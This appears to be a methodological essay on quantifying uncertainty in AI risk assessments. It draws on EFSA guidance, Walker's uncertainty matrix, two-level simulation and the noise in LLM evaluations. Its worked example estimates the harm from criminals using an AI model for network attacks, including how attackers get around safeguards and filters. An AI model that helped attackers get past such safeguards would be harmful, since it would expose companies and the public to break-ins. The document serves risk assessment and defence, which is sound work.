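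The nature of an uncertainty is whether it comes from variability or from lack of knowledge, and it does not follow from the level. The number of attacks next year is uncertain because of variability, since it depends on what many people decide to do, yet assessors may have no defensible probability distribution for it. A model's success rate on a fixed test is uncertain because of lack of knowledge, but assessors can estimate it well with ordinary statistics.

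Walker and colleagues want a complete inventory of uncertainties, and accept that one source of uncertainty may belong in several cells of the matrix. Benford and colleagues ask assessors to examine an assessment's evidence and methods systematically, but not to spend too long matching each uncertainty to a type, because the types exist to help people notice uncertainties. This is the better advice for a team with two weeks before a model's release.

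### From a test result to harm

Consider criminals who use a publicly available AI model to break into company networks. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate the extra yearly harm as

ΔH = N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. They add up the results over all types of attack and scale the total by how far the developer restricts access. Their numbers are illustrative guesses in many places, as they say themselves, but the calculation gives a natural order for the inventory.

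Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate extends from about 26% to 88%.

The model's true capability may be higher than the test suggests. Success on this exercise rose by up to 59% when testers allowed 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A criminal with a bigger budget or better tools could do better still. Running the same test again would not remove this uncertainty, because it is about conditions the testers did not try.

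Success on a simulated network does not establish that a model would be useful to a real attacker, because a real company has its own defenders and oddities. Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory results can settle how a model will behave elsewhere. The estimate also depends on the structure of the threat model. If an attacker must complete every step, the analyst multiplies the chances of the steps. If the attacker can get in either by phishing or through a software flaw, and the two routes work independently with chances p and q, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). When each route works 30% of the time, that is 51%, whereas an analyst who allowed for only one route would have written 30%.

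The number of actors and how often each one tries depend on motives and profits, which capability tests don't measure. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds attacks in proportion to those that already happen. They caution that if models can attack without supervision at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the models' abilities rather than the number of criminals.

Safeguards are the least well-measured step. An assessor would need to know how often banned users pass identity checks, how often disguised requests get through, how many accounts thieves take over, and how secure the model's weights are. Anterola and colleagues used their own judgement instead. They note that the measurements are scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and that some may not be public. Determined attackers will also look for methods that nobody has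 tested.

The last step is to calculate harm. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. They hold the harm per successful attack fixed, so the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that AI makes a single enormous attack more likely.

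Entered in the scheme of Walker and colleagues, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Typical uncertainty | Location | Level | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Few runs | Parameter | Statistical | Both |
| True capability | Untried budgets, prompts and tools | Parameter | Scenario | Lack of knowledge |
| Usefulness to a real actor | Real defences and alternative routes | Structure, parameters | Scenario | Mainly lack of knowledge |
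| Number of actors | Who will try, and how often | Input | Scenario | Mainly variability |
| Safeguards | Untested ways around them | Parameter | Scenario to recognised ignorance | Both |
| Harm | Ordinary losses; a rare, very large attack | Input, structure | Statistical for the first, recognised ignorance for the second | Both |

Context has no row because it concerns the whole chain, including the choice between yearly losses and a single incident.

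### Ranking the entries

A list of uncertainties is inadequate if it covers only the first row of this table. Assessors may stop there because they can calculate a confidence interval for a test in minutes. Suppose the testers ran the network attack 1,000 times and the model succeeded in 600. The interval would shrink to between 57% and 63%, but the doubts about real networks, numbers of attackers and safeguards would be just as large. Walker and colleagues warn that focusing only on statistical uncertainty assumes that the analyst's model describes reality reasonably well and that the data represent the circumstances in which people will use the model. Where either assumption fails, they would give the deeper kinds of uncertainty more attention than the statistical kind.

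The opposite failure is a list of forty caveats in no particular order. However candid the list looks, a chief executive can't tell from it which caveats could reverse the decision. Benford and colleagues rank uncertainties by combining how large each one is with how strongly it affects the result. Walker and colleagues note that even ignorance may be irrelevant if it concerns a minor component.

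Sensitivity analysis is the usual way to produce the ranking. In its simplest form, the analyst moves one input from its lowest to its highest plausible value, holds the others at their central values, and records how much the result changes. The analyst repeats this for each input and ranks the inputs by the size of the change. If the result is a product of the inputs, raising one from its low to its high value multiplies the result by the ratio of those two values, whatever the other inputs are. An input known within a factor of ten therefore ranks above one known within a factor of three.

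For public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues arrive at a central figure of $67.9 billion in extra harm per year. Their what-if calculations, and the proportions they assume, give these movements:

| Input | Values tried | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective access after safeguards, relative to public access | 100% down to 1.5% | $67.9 billion down to about $1 billion |
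| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $100 billion to $1 trillion | About $14 billion to $136 billion |
| Share of the extra harm from common attacks that AI-assisted defence prevents | None to 75% | $67.9 billion down to $30.7 billion |
| Success at two attack steps, with estimates partly borrowed from a different kind of attack | 50–80% and 70–95% | No change |

The two steps in the last row more than double the estimated success of one chain of attack, from about 5% to 12%, but the total does not use that estimate, so they can go at the bottom of the list.

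The order also depends on the question. If the question is whether public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, the cost of cybercrime hardly matters despite its tenfold range, because the extra harm would be about $6 billion even at the lowest cost and with the strongest defence in the table. If the question is about access for vetted customers only, the estimate is much closer to $1 billion, and the cost of cybercrime could change the answer. Assessors should therefore rank uncertainties by whether they could change the conclusion, not just by how far they move the estimate.

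One-at-a-time analysis misses combinations, such as a rise in attacks that also overwhelms the defenders. It also depends on the ranges assessors give it, so an input they are overconfident about will rank too low. For doubts about structure, which have no range, Benford and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment with a different structure. In the network example, that means calculating the result once with a single way in and once with two. Where this is impossible, assessors can score the size and the influence of an uncertainty separately on a simple scale, and explain the scores.

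A ranking also helps a developer decide what to test next, which Murray and colleagues list as a benefit of risk models. On these figures, a developer that can fund only one more study should find out how often people get around its access controls rather than run the simulated attack another hundred times. The ranking may be different for the next model, and Walker and colleagues caution that an uncertainty matrix describes an issue only at one point in time.

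## Separating chance variation from lack of knowledge

The inventory for the network attack classifies the uncertainty in half of the steps as "both" chance variation and lack of knowledge. That may be accurate, but it gives the developer little to act on, because further research can reduce a lack of knowledge, whereas chance variation calls for a different response, such as a second safeguard. Separating the two takes some arithmetic and can change the final probability as well as its description.

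### Two dice

Abrahamsson's *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002) borrows an example from the risk analyst Hofer. Someone repeatedly throws die A, while die B lies untouched under a cover. The next number on A and the number on B are both uncertain. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the throws of A have a frequency. B has only one true value, so a probability for it can only describe what the observer knows. Lifting the cover would remove the uncertainty about B, but nothing similar would reveal the next number on A.

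Real assessments usually involve both chance variation and lack of knowledge. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats the timing of a detector's false alarms as chance. It treats uncertainty about possible attackers' goals, motives and capabilities as a lack of knowledge, which intelligence work may reduce. Analysts may also not know how often the detector raises false alarms, but they can find out by testing it.

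When assessors know the chances only roughly, the probability of failure is itself uncertain. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, both of which vary. With the spreads the paper assumes, the load has a 0.27% chance of exceeding the strength. But engineers have to estimate the average strength from a limited number of tests. If the true average were 45, the same calculation would give about 1%, nearly four times as much.

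### How the model sets the dividing line

Li and colleagues describe chance as a property of the structure and lack of knowledge as a property of the person analysing it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, more pragmatically call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By this definition, a throw of die A counts as chance because nobody plans to film the hand and calculate the bounces. Similarly, a language model's software uses random numbers to choose words, so a user can't predict the exact answer, but an engineer who controls those numbers can often reproduce it.

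The choice of model can change how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of guidance on earthquake hazards, compares two ways of modelling earthquakes in the eastern United States. Analysts can treat them as random events spread evenly over a region, or trace them to individual faults whose number, position and stress are largely unknown. Both models give about the same average estimate of the hazard, but the fault model contains far more epistemic uncertainty, so it produces a much wider range of hazard curves and a different median curve. A regulator who relies on the average would reach the same decision with either model, but one who relies on the median or a high percentile might not.

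The National Academies panel doubted that analysts always need to separate chance from lack of knowledge. It pointed out that a rational person should accept the same bet on a coin before it is tossed and after it has landed but is still hidden. The toss changes the uncertainty from chance to lack of knowledge but leaves the odds the same.

The panel made an exception for cases where the estimate may change during the life of a project. If new research pushes the estimated hazard of a finished building above a legal limit, the owner has to pay for expensive strengthening, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain. The owner should therefore consider how far the estimate could move. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give another reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when an event can happen more than once. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other,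 and an analyst who mistakes it for chance may miss this dependence.

### One hundred attempts a year

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to cause a serious incident with an AI model. The assessors suspect a weakness in the safeguards but cannot confirm it. If the weakness exists, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The assessors consider the two possibilities equally likely. If attempts are independent for a given success rate p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

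| Probability of at least one success | Rate is 1 in 10,000 | Rate is 1 in 100 | Average of these two results | Rate is certainly 0.505% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year (100 attempts) | 1.0% | 63% | 32% | 40% |
| Ten years (1,000 attempts) | 10% | Over 99.9% | 55% | 99% |

The rate in the last column, 0.505%, is the mean of the two possible rates. Putting this mean into the formula overstates the result over ten years, giving 99% instead of 55%. The assessors think there is an even chance that the weakness does not exist, and in that case even 1,000 attempts will probably all fail. Their ignorance does not average out across attempts, because every attempt has the same unknown rate. Abrahamsson makes the general point that random variation partly cancels out in a risk analysis, while lack of knowledge does not.

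An analyst can make the same mistake with yearly figures. If they treat each year as independent, the 32% becomes a 98% chance of an incident within ten years.

Using the mean rate can also understate the danger. The chance of ten or more successes in ten years is about 27% when the assessors are unsure which rate is right, but only about 3% if they are sure the rate is 0.505%. A developer that ignores the shared weakness will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one incident and underestimate the chance of many.

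Experience also counts for more when the rate is unknown. Suppose a year passes without a success. This had a 99% chance of happening at the low rate and a 37% chance at the high one. By Bayes' rule, the credence in the high rate falls from 50% to

0.37 / (0.37 + 0.99) ≈ 27%

and the chance of an incident in the following year falls from 32% to 18%. If there is at least one success instead, the credence in the high rate rises to 98%, and the chance for the following year rises to 62%. The safeguards are the same in both cases, and only the assessors' knowledge has changed. If they had been certain that the rate was 0.505%, neither result would have changed their forecast of 40%.

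This is the AI counterpart of the building that needs strengthening. If the estimate jumps to 62%, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access, but one that has published the model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore take that possible jump more seriously before release, even though both developers start from the same 32%.

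### Dividing the variance

The law of total variance measures how much each kind of uncertainty contributes. If N is the number of successes and p the unknown rate, then

Var(N) = E[Var(N | p)] + Var(E[N | p])

The first term on the right is the variance due to chance at a fixed rate, averaged over the rates the assessors think possible. The second is the variance in the expected number of successes due to not knowing the rate.

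In the example, chance contributes 0.50 over one year and ignorance contributes 0.245, about a third of the total. Over ten years, the contributions are 5.0 and 24.5, so ignorance accounts for 83%. Its share rises because the chance term grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the ignorance term grows with the square of that number. A study that established the correct rate would therefore remove most of the uncertainty about the decade, but only about a third of the uncertainty about next year.

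These shares help in planning research but are less useful for describing a catastrophic risk, because variance does not show how likely extreme outcomes are. Abrahamsson raises this problem for methods that produce only a mean and a variance, especially for unlikely accidents with severe consequences.

### Simulating in two loops

Most threat models have too many uncertain quantities to solve with a formula. Analysts can instead use a two-level Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values and records the results.

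The outer loop represents what the assessors do not know by drawing one value for each unknown fact, such as the model's true capability and whether the safeguards have a weakness. The inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates the year perhaps 10,000 times, varying only chance events, such as which of the year's attempts succeed. The share of simulated years with an incident is one estimate of the yearly probability. The outer loop then draws new values, and the inner loop runs again.

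With 1,000 outer draws, the 100-attempts example would produce about 500 results near 1% and 500 near 63%. Their average is 32%, but the full set shows that hardly any result is close to it. With more unknowns, the output becomes a family of curves like the one Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

Modelers can easily put a quantity in the wrong loop. If the program draws a new success rate for every attempt, instead of one rate for all 100, it treats lack of knowledge as chance. It then gives 40% for one year and 99% for ten, the same as for a known rate of 0.505%. Reviewers of a simulation in an AI risk model should check how often it redraws each unknown.

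*On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) also warns that two-stage simulation may lead people to misread the upper and lower bounds on the estimated probabilities. In the example, the bounds of 1% and 63% follow from the two rates the assessors chose to consider, but readers may mistake them for limits established by data. If the true rate is 1 in 20, the chance of an incident within a year is above 99%, and running more simulations with the same two rates would not reveal this.

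The outer loop also needs a weight for each possibility. If the assessors can't defend equal weights, they can report only that the probability lies between 1% and 63%. Li and colleagues describe a formal version of this method, the probability box, which sets upper and lower bounds on a whole probability distribution but doesn't indicate which values between them are more plausible.

### Choosing a level of analysis

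A two-level analysis takes more work than many decisions justify. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treatment and discusses when the fullest one is worth the effort. The table applies these levels to one year of the example.

| Level | What the assessors do | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the hazard | The model could help attackers cause a serious incident |
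| 1 | Assume the worst case | The largest loss an incident could cause, with no probability |
| 2 | Use a plausible upper bound | 63%, from the higher rate |
| 3 | Use a best estimate | 40%, from the mean rate |
| 4 | Combine chance and ignorance in one distribution | 32% |
| 5 | Keep chance and ignorance separate | Even odds that the probability is 1% or 63% |

Each of the lower levels has its uses. Identifying the hazard is enough if a precaution is cheap and obviously sensible. A worst case is enough if the decision depends only on the largest possible loss, though Abrahamsson notes that someone can always imagine a worse one. Upper bounds are simple and cautious, but unreliable for comparing risks because one team may have been more cautious than another.

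A best estimate avoids deliberate pessimism but does not show how far off it could be. In a European exercise that Abrahamsson describes, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often an accident would kill at least 100 people differed by up to a factor of about 100. Because the facility was the same, the differences came from the teams' methods, models and assumptions rather than from chance. A decision-maker who saw only one team's best estimate would not have known how much the estimates varied.

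Level 4 is enough for a single decision when the developer is unlikely to learn more. Level 5 is worth the effort if the developer could pay for more research, expects to learn from experience, or faces the same unknown many times. These conditions are common for AI models, because developers test them repeatedly and millions of people may use them.

Even so, assessors should start with something simpler. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter on environmental health risks, recommends making an analysis more sophisticated only until the best choice is clear. If the developer will tolerate at most a 0.1% chance of an incident per year, both possible rates in the example are too high, and assessors don't need to find out which is right. If the limit is 5%, the decision depends entirely on which rate is right. Computing time may also matter, because a two-level simulation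 repeats all the inner draws for each outer draw. By Abrahamsson's figures, it can take from 160,000 to 2.5 billion times as long as a single calculation. This is usually practical for a simple threat model, but may not be for a detailed simulation of an epidemic.

### Applying the split to AI tests

A model's answers to the same question can vary by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from testing one set of questions instead of another equally good set. By the law of total variance, the variances from these two sources add up to the total. Suppose half of the possible questions are easy and half are hard, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 10% chance for each hard one. Prediction noise then contributes a variance of 0.09 per question and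 data noise 0.16. A single run of a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Unlimited repeats on the same questions would reduce this only to 4 points.

Wang calls data noise irreducible, which is correct for a fixed set of questions, but a tester who can write more questions can reduce it. Here too, the label depends on what the analyst can do. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variance of test results into nine components, including differences in wording between equivalent prompts.

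Variation between users needs separate treatment, because an average can conceal it. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help. Every novice might have a 5% chance on each independent attempt, in which case about 64% of them would succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Or one novice in 20 might have a talent for the work and succeed every time, while the others always fail. The proportion would then stay at 5% however often they tried. To distinguish these cases, a trial must give each person several attempts.

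Further study can describe the differences between people more accurately, but it will not reduce them. The National Academies chapter on health risks points out that better descriptions help managers focus on the people at greatest risk instead of the average person. Similarly, an AI developer might apply stricter checks to users with laboratory training, if those users could do the most harm with the model's help.

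The model's full capability is harder to establish. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Bringing it out, which evaluators call elicitation, can involve better prompts, additional tools or further training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain tasks requiring a model to act on its own, the elicitation method made a much larger difference than the model version.

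As with the simulated network attack, a narrow confidence interval does not show whether better tools would raise the model's score, because the interval's width depends only on the score and the number of questions. If a model answers 40% of 10,000 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 41%, even if better tools would raise the score to 70%.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran into the same problem when it published 95% intervals for a rule on air pollution. The intervals covered sampling error in studies of health effects and of how people value them, but the calculation treated the agency's models of emissions and of how pollution spreads as if they had no error. The National Academies committee concluded that the intervals did not reflect the true level of confidence. The EPA had disclosed the omission in words, but the published numbers still seemed to cover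 all the uncertainty.

Some AI evaluations don't even report sampling error. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed tests of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the time, the results had no estimate of variability.

Testers usually need different tests, rather than more repetitions of the same one, to learn about hidden capability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. A few intensive attempts, in which people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, can reveal more about its upper limit.

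A failed test is also stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the method is better at revealing that ability. Suppose testers think it equally likely that a model has the ability or lacks it, and that a model without it never passes. If their method reveals the ability in 90% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If the method reveals it in only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 44%. Repeating the weak method a thousand times will hardly help if every run fails for the same reason, such as a missing tool. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore recommends trying the method on a reference model known to have the ability, to estimate how often the method works.

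*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Changing labels and adaptive attackers

The split depends on the model, so critics can reasonably ask whether it is worth making. Suppose half of a developer's releases contain the weakness from the 100-attempts example. One analyst treats its presence in the latest release as chance and reports a 32% probability of an incident. Another treats it as an unknown fact about this release and reports that the probability is either 1% or 63%. Neither is wrong, and the second analyst's two figures average to 32%.

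But whichever label they use, both analysts must treat the weakness as shared by all 100 attempts. If the first analyst gave each attempt an independent chance of meeting it, the answer would be 40%. An analyst who sorts uncertainties into two loops has to decide whether the attempts share a cause, which is a question about the world.

Assessors can also check whether the labels affect the decision. In a reactor safety study, PNNL, a US government laboratory, classified the uncertainties in different ways and checked whether the conclusions held. The National Academies earthquake panel suggested reporting each expert's estimate of the average hazard instead of percentile curves. These averages do not depend on the labels, and the differences between them give some idea of how far the overall estimate might move as knowledge improves.

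Adaptive attackers pose a more serious difficulty because, unlike dice, they respond to changes in the rules. An attacker who runs into a new filter will look for a way around it and may share what works. In the example, suppose the success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 after 25 attempts because somebody has published a method. The yearly chance of an incident is then 53%, but an analyst who estimated the rate from the first 25 attempts would have expected about 1%.

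Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to future attacks, and a quiet year is weaker evidence than the fall from 50% to 27% suggests. Separating chance from lack of knowledge still helps, because it keeps analysts from treating an attacker's choices as random noise around a stable rate. They can model the discovery of a new attack method in the outer loop, with its own timing and probability, and look for signs of it on the forums where attackers exchange methods. When they can't defend any probability for such a discovery, they should record that separately rather than hide it inside a simulation.

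### The debate in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same two terms for a model's uncertainty about its own answers. A standard formula divides the total uncertainty about an answer y to a question x, measured as entropy H, into two parts:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

θ stands for the model's internal parameters. Suppose we train many versions of a model that all fit the available data and ask each one a true-or-false question. If every version gives 50% to each answer, all of the uncertainty is aleatory (the first term). If half give 100% to "true" and half give 100% to "false", all of it is epistemic (the second term).

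Developers of large language models rarely have many versions to compare. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that there is no practical way to estimate the second term for models of this size, and uses a variance-based approximation instead.

Some researchers doubt the division between chance variation and lack of knowledge. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it "too crude" for language models, but accepts that it may provide a conceptual foundation. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the classical definitions contradict each other in open-ended conversations. For example, if a user asks when "the war" ended, a model that must answer at once cannot reduce the ambiguity, but a model that can ask which war the user means can remove it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* proposes separating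 three sources of uncertainty, namely ambiguous inputs, gaps in knowledge and randomness in generating the answer.

Other researchers still distinguish chance variation from lack of knowledge. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) developed neural networks that express a lack of knowledge as a set of possible probability distributions, and found that they detected unfamiliar inputs better than conventional methods. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the two are difficult to separate fully, but tries to keep ambiguity small with carefully prepared questions.

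The critics have a strong case against computing one aleatory and one epistemic score for each answer and treating both as facts about the model. Assessors who receive such scores should ask how the developer estimated them. But a threat model mainly deals with the assessors' uncertainty about the AI system, not the uncertainty in the system's answers. A language model could show no uncertainty in any answer while its developer remained unsure whether it would help an attacker. Assessors can classify the developer's uncertainty without dividing the model's entropy into two parts. They only have to ask whether a feasible test could change their estimate, and whether they could run it before the next model makes the result out of date.

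## Stating probabilities and what they leave out: the European Food Safety Authority's guidance

After assessors have worded their question and listed what they don't know, they still have to write a conclusion. AI developers have usually described the risk with an adjective. The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance requires its scientists to express as much of their uncertainty as they can in numbers. These scientists advise the European Commission and national governments on subjects ranging from food contaminants to plant pests, often with little data and a deadline. Some of them objected to the requirement, and outside critics warned that it could backfire.

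### Why EFSA wrote the guidance

The EU founded EFSA in 2002, after the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"). Lofstedt and Bouder (2017), two specialists in risk communication, report in *Evidence based Uncertainty analysis* that no more than 12% of citizens trusted their national regulators after the crisis. Part of the response was to be more open about the science, but openness about uncertainty came more slowly. In 2006, EFSA's Scientific Committee only "strongly encouraged" EFSA's panels to evaluate uncertainty systematically. In January 2018, after two drafts and a trial, the Committee published a 39-page guidance and a 282-page supporting opinion, and made the practice compulsory.

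Benford and colleagues set an "unconditional" requirement that every assessment say which sources of uncertainty the assessors found and what their combined effect on the conclusion is. Assessors may choose their methods, but they can't omit this statement, even when an urgent request leaves them only days or hours. Having less time adds uncertainty, so urgent assessments need the statement at least as much as others do.

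During the trial, some people suggested that certain kinds of work did not need an uncertainty analysis. Benford and colleagues replied that officials ask EFSA a question because they are unsure of the answer and their decision depends on it. If the uncertainty made no difference, officials could guess and save the expense. Likewise, an AI company's board has no use for a risk report unless some possible finding would change what the company does.

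EFSA planned to apply the rule to general risk assessments first, starting in mid-2018, and later to regulated products, which need official authorisation.

### Four types of assessment

The amount of work an uncertainty analysis takes depends on the type of assessment. A standardised assessment, which is used for many applications to sell a regulated product, follows a fixed procedure from start to finish. The procedure already allows for the usual uncertainties. For example, toxicologists often use a default factor of 100 to cover differences between animals and humans and among humans. Assessors look only for uncertainties the procedure does not cover, such as those from a badly reported study. If they find none, they say so and stop.

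A case-specific assessment has no standard procedure to rely on, so the assessors must analyse all the uncertainties themselves. In an urgent assessment, they judge all the uncertainties together in one step and accept a rougher answer. The remaining type is writing or revising the standard procedures. Here the assessors estimate how reliably a procedure will give enough protection across the whole class of products, and decision-makers say how reliable it has to be. EFSA calls this calibration, and it entitles later assessors to rely on the default factors without arguing about them again.

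Most AI threat models are case-specific, and they are also urgent when the release is two weeks away. A developer could create a standardised procedure with a rule such as "a model that scores below 50% on this test gets ordinary safeguards". But it would first have to find out how often the rule would give a dangerous model only ordinary safeguards. That requires a set of models whose dangers are already known, which is much harder to obtain than a set of well-studied chemicals.

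### From a list to a probability

The table lists the main steps for a case-specific assessment. The example question is whether small criminal groups using an AI model will cause at least one network break-in costing $1 billion or more next year.

| Step | What the assessors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Check every input and method, and list the uncertainties | Few test runs, untried tools, unknown number of attackers |
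| Prioritise | Rank them by size and by influence on the result | Safeguards rank above the number of test runs |
| Divide | Choose which to judge separately and which together | Attackers, capability and safeguards separately |
| Quantify | Give each part a probability, a range or a distribution | Less than 10% probability of more than 200 serious attempts |
| Combine | Calculate the joint result where possible | Multiply attempts by the chance of success |
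| Characterise overall uncertainty | Allow for what the calculation omits, and describe what nobody could quantify | Attackers may use a route that the threat model lacks |
| Report | Give the probability and what it does not cover | Two or three sentences in the summary |

Assessors can save time by judging all the uncertainties together instead of dividing them into parts. Benford and colleagues recommend assessing at least the larger uncertainties separately and combining them by calculation, because people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads.

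To quantify a part, assessors should analyse data if they have any and otherwise ask experts, with more formal elicitation for the parts that matter most. They may treat a study's 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value only if they have no other important information about the quantity, find the values in the interval plausible, and see no problem with the study's reliability or relevance. The interval of 26% to 88% for Claude Mythos Preview's success on the simulated network does not meet these conditions if the question is about real networks, because assessors know that a larger token budget raises the score and that real companies defend themselves. They would have to adjust the range or the probability attached to it.

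A calculation nearly always leaves out some uncertainty, if only about whether its steps fit together as the assessors assumed. Assessors can adjust the result by judgement, but Benford and colleagues warn that people adjust too little from a number they have already seen. They suggest making a first adjustment, then discussing what might require a bigger one. A more rigorous method is to estimate separately how far the calculated result could be from the truth, for example between a third and five times the true figure, and combine this estimate with the result by simulation.

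Before publishing, the assessors check that the conclusion and the uncertainty analysis agree. If the conclusion is worded confidently but the analysis gives it a probability of 60%, one of the two needs rewriting.

### The probability scale

Experts often find it easier to choose a range than to name an exact probability, so EFSA gives them a standard set:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
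| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% |

Assessors first choose a probability range, then use the word assigned to it. In the report they must print the numbers beside the word, as in "unlikely (10–33% probability)", and they may not use the word for any other range. Benford and colleagues cite experiments in which readers interpreted such terms more consistently when the numbers appeared next to them.

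The ranges are an aid, and experts who can give a more precise probability should do so. If a single range would overstate what they know, they can select several or write their own. A very unsure expert can start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges that are not credible. If the expert cannot rule out any of them, the probability is anywhere from 0% to 100% and the finding is "inconclusive".

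The scale is for uncertainty, not variability. Assessors can use "extremely unlikely (1–5%)" for the probability that more than 1% of people will fall ill, but they must not use it to mean that 1–5% of people will fall ill, because that is a frequency in a population. Similarly, in AI testing, they could use the term for the probability that the success rate of jailbreak attempts in real use is above 3%, but not to report that 3% of attempts succeed.

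EFSA adapted the scale from the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose ranges overlap. On the IPCC's scale "likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes "very likely". EFSA separated the ranges after its experts working on the chemical bisphenol A were sometimes sure that a probability was above 66% but below 90%. It also considered the IPCC's term for the lowest range, "exceptionally unlikely", too strong for a probability of 1% and replaced it with "almost impossible", although that term is hardly weaker.

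The two bodies also differ on when to use numbers. The IPCC reserves its scale for findings with robust evidence or high agreement among experts. EFSA sets no such condition, because assessors can reflect weak evidence by giving a wider range. EFSA's approach suits AI assessments better, because requiring robust evidence would exclude most of the questions people care about.

### Adding up bounds

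A probability bound is a partial statement of what an expert believes, such as "there is less than a 10% probability that this quantity exceeds some value." Assessors can combine several such statements by simple addition, using a method called probability bounds analysis.

In the example that Benford and colleagues give, people take in a substance with a food. The intake is the concentration in the food multiplied by the amount eaten. Experts judge that

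- the probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg is less than 10%, and
- the probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day is less than 5%.

If neither quantity exceeds its limit, the intake cannot exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day. For a higher intake, at least one of them must be over. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

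P(intake > 2 mg/day) < 10% + 5% = 15%

The 15% bound holds however the two uncertainties are related, so the experts do not need to know the relationship. If the two quantities cannot both be over their limits, the chance that at least one is over can approach 15%. If they are independent, it is at most 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. If consumption is over its limit only when the concentration is too, it is at most 10%.

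This is valuable for AI because the inputs to a threat model often rise together. An AI model that makes attacks more likely to succeed will probably also attract more attackers. Suppose assessors judge that there is less than a 10% probability that criminals will make more than 200 serious attempts next year, and less than a 5% probability that the average chance of success per attempt exceeds 1 in 10,000. The same addition gives a probability of less than 15% that the expected number of successes exceeds 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02.

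Unfortunately, this says little about whether a catastrophe will happen. Where the bound holds, the chance of at least one success is no more than 2%. But the assessors have said nothing about how bad things could get in the other 15% of cases. If success were certain there, the overall chance would be

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.02 ≈ 17%

The true figure may be far lower, but assessors can't conclude that from these judgements. The combined bound gets looser as inputs are added, since ten bounds of 5% each add up to 50%. EFSA allows assessors to try other limits, provided each new bound is an honest judgement and does not contradict the others. If the combined bound is still too loose for the decision, assessors need full probability distributions and an account of how the inputs depend on each other.

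### When experts can't give a number

Experts will not be able to quantify every uncertainty. EFSA asks them to give a probability that covers the ones they can quantify, and to describe alongside it each one they leave out. For each omitted uncertainty, the assessors state which part of the assessment it affects and how, what causes it, why they could not quantify it, what they assumed about it, and what might reduce it. If they state no assumption, they have usually still assumed that the missing factor has no effect.

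When assessors leave an uncertainty out of the probability, they may not say how large or how likely its effect is, so they can't use words such as "minor", "large", "unlikely" or "negligible". Benford and colleagues reason that an expert who can call an uncertainty minor knows something about its size and should include it in the probability, at least roughly. This is the most demanding rule in the guidance, and I think the best one, because it stops assessors from dismissing a problem with an adjective that nobody can check.

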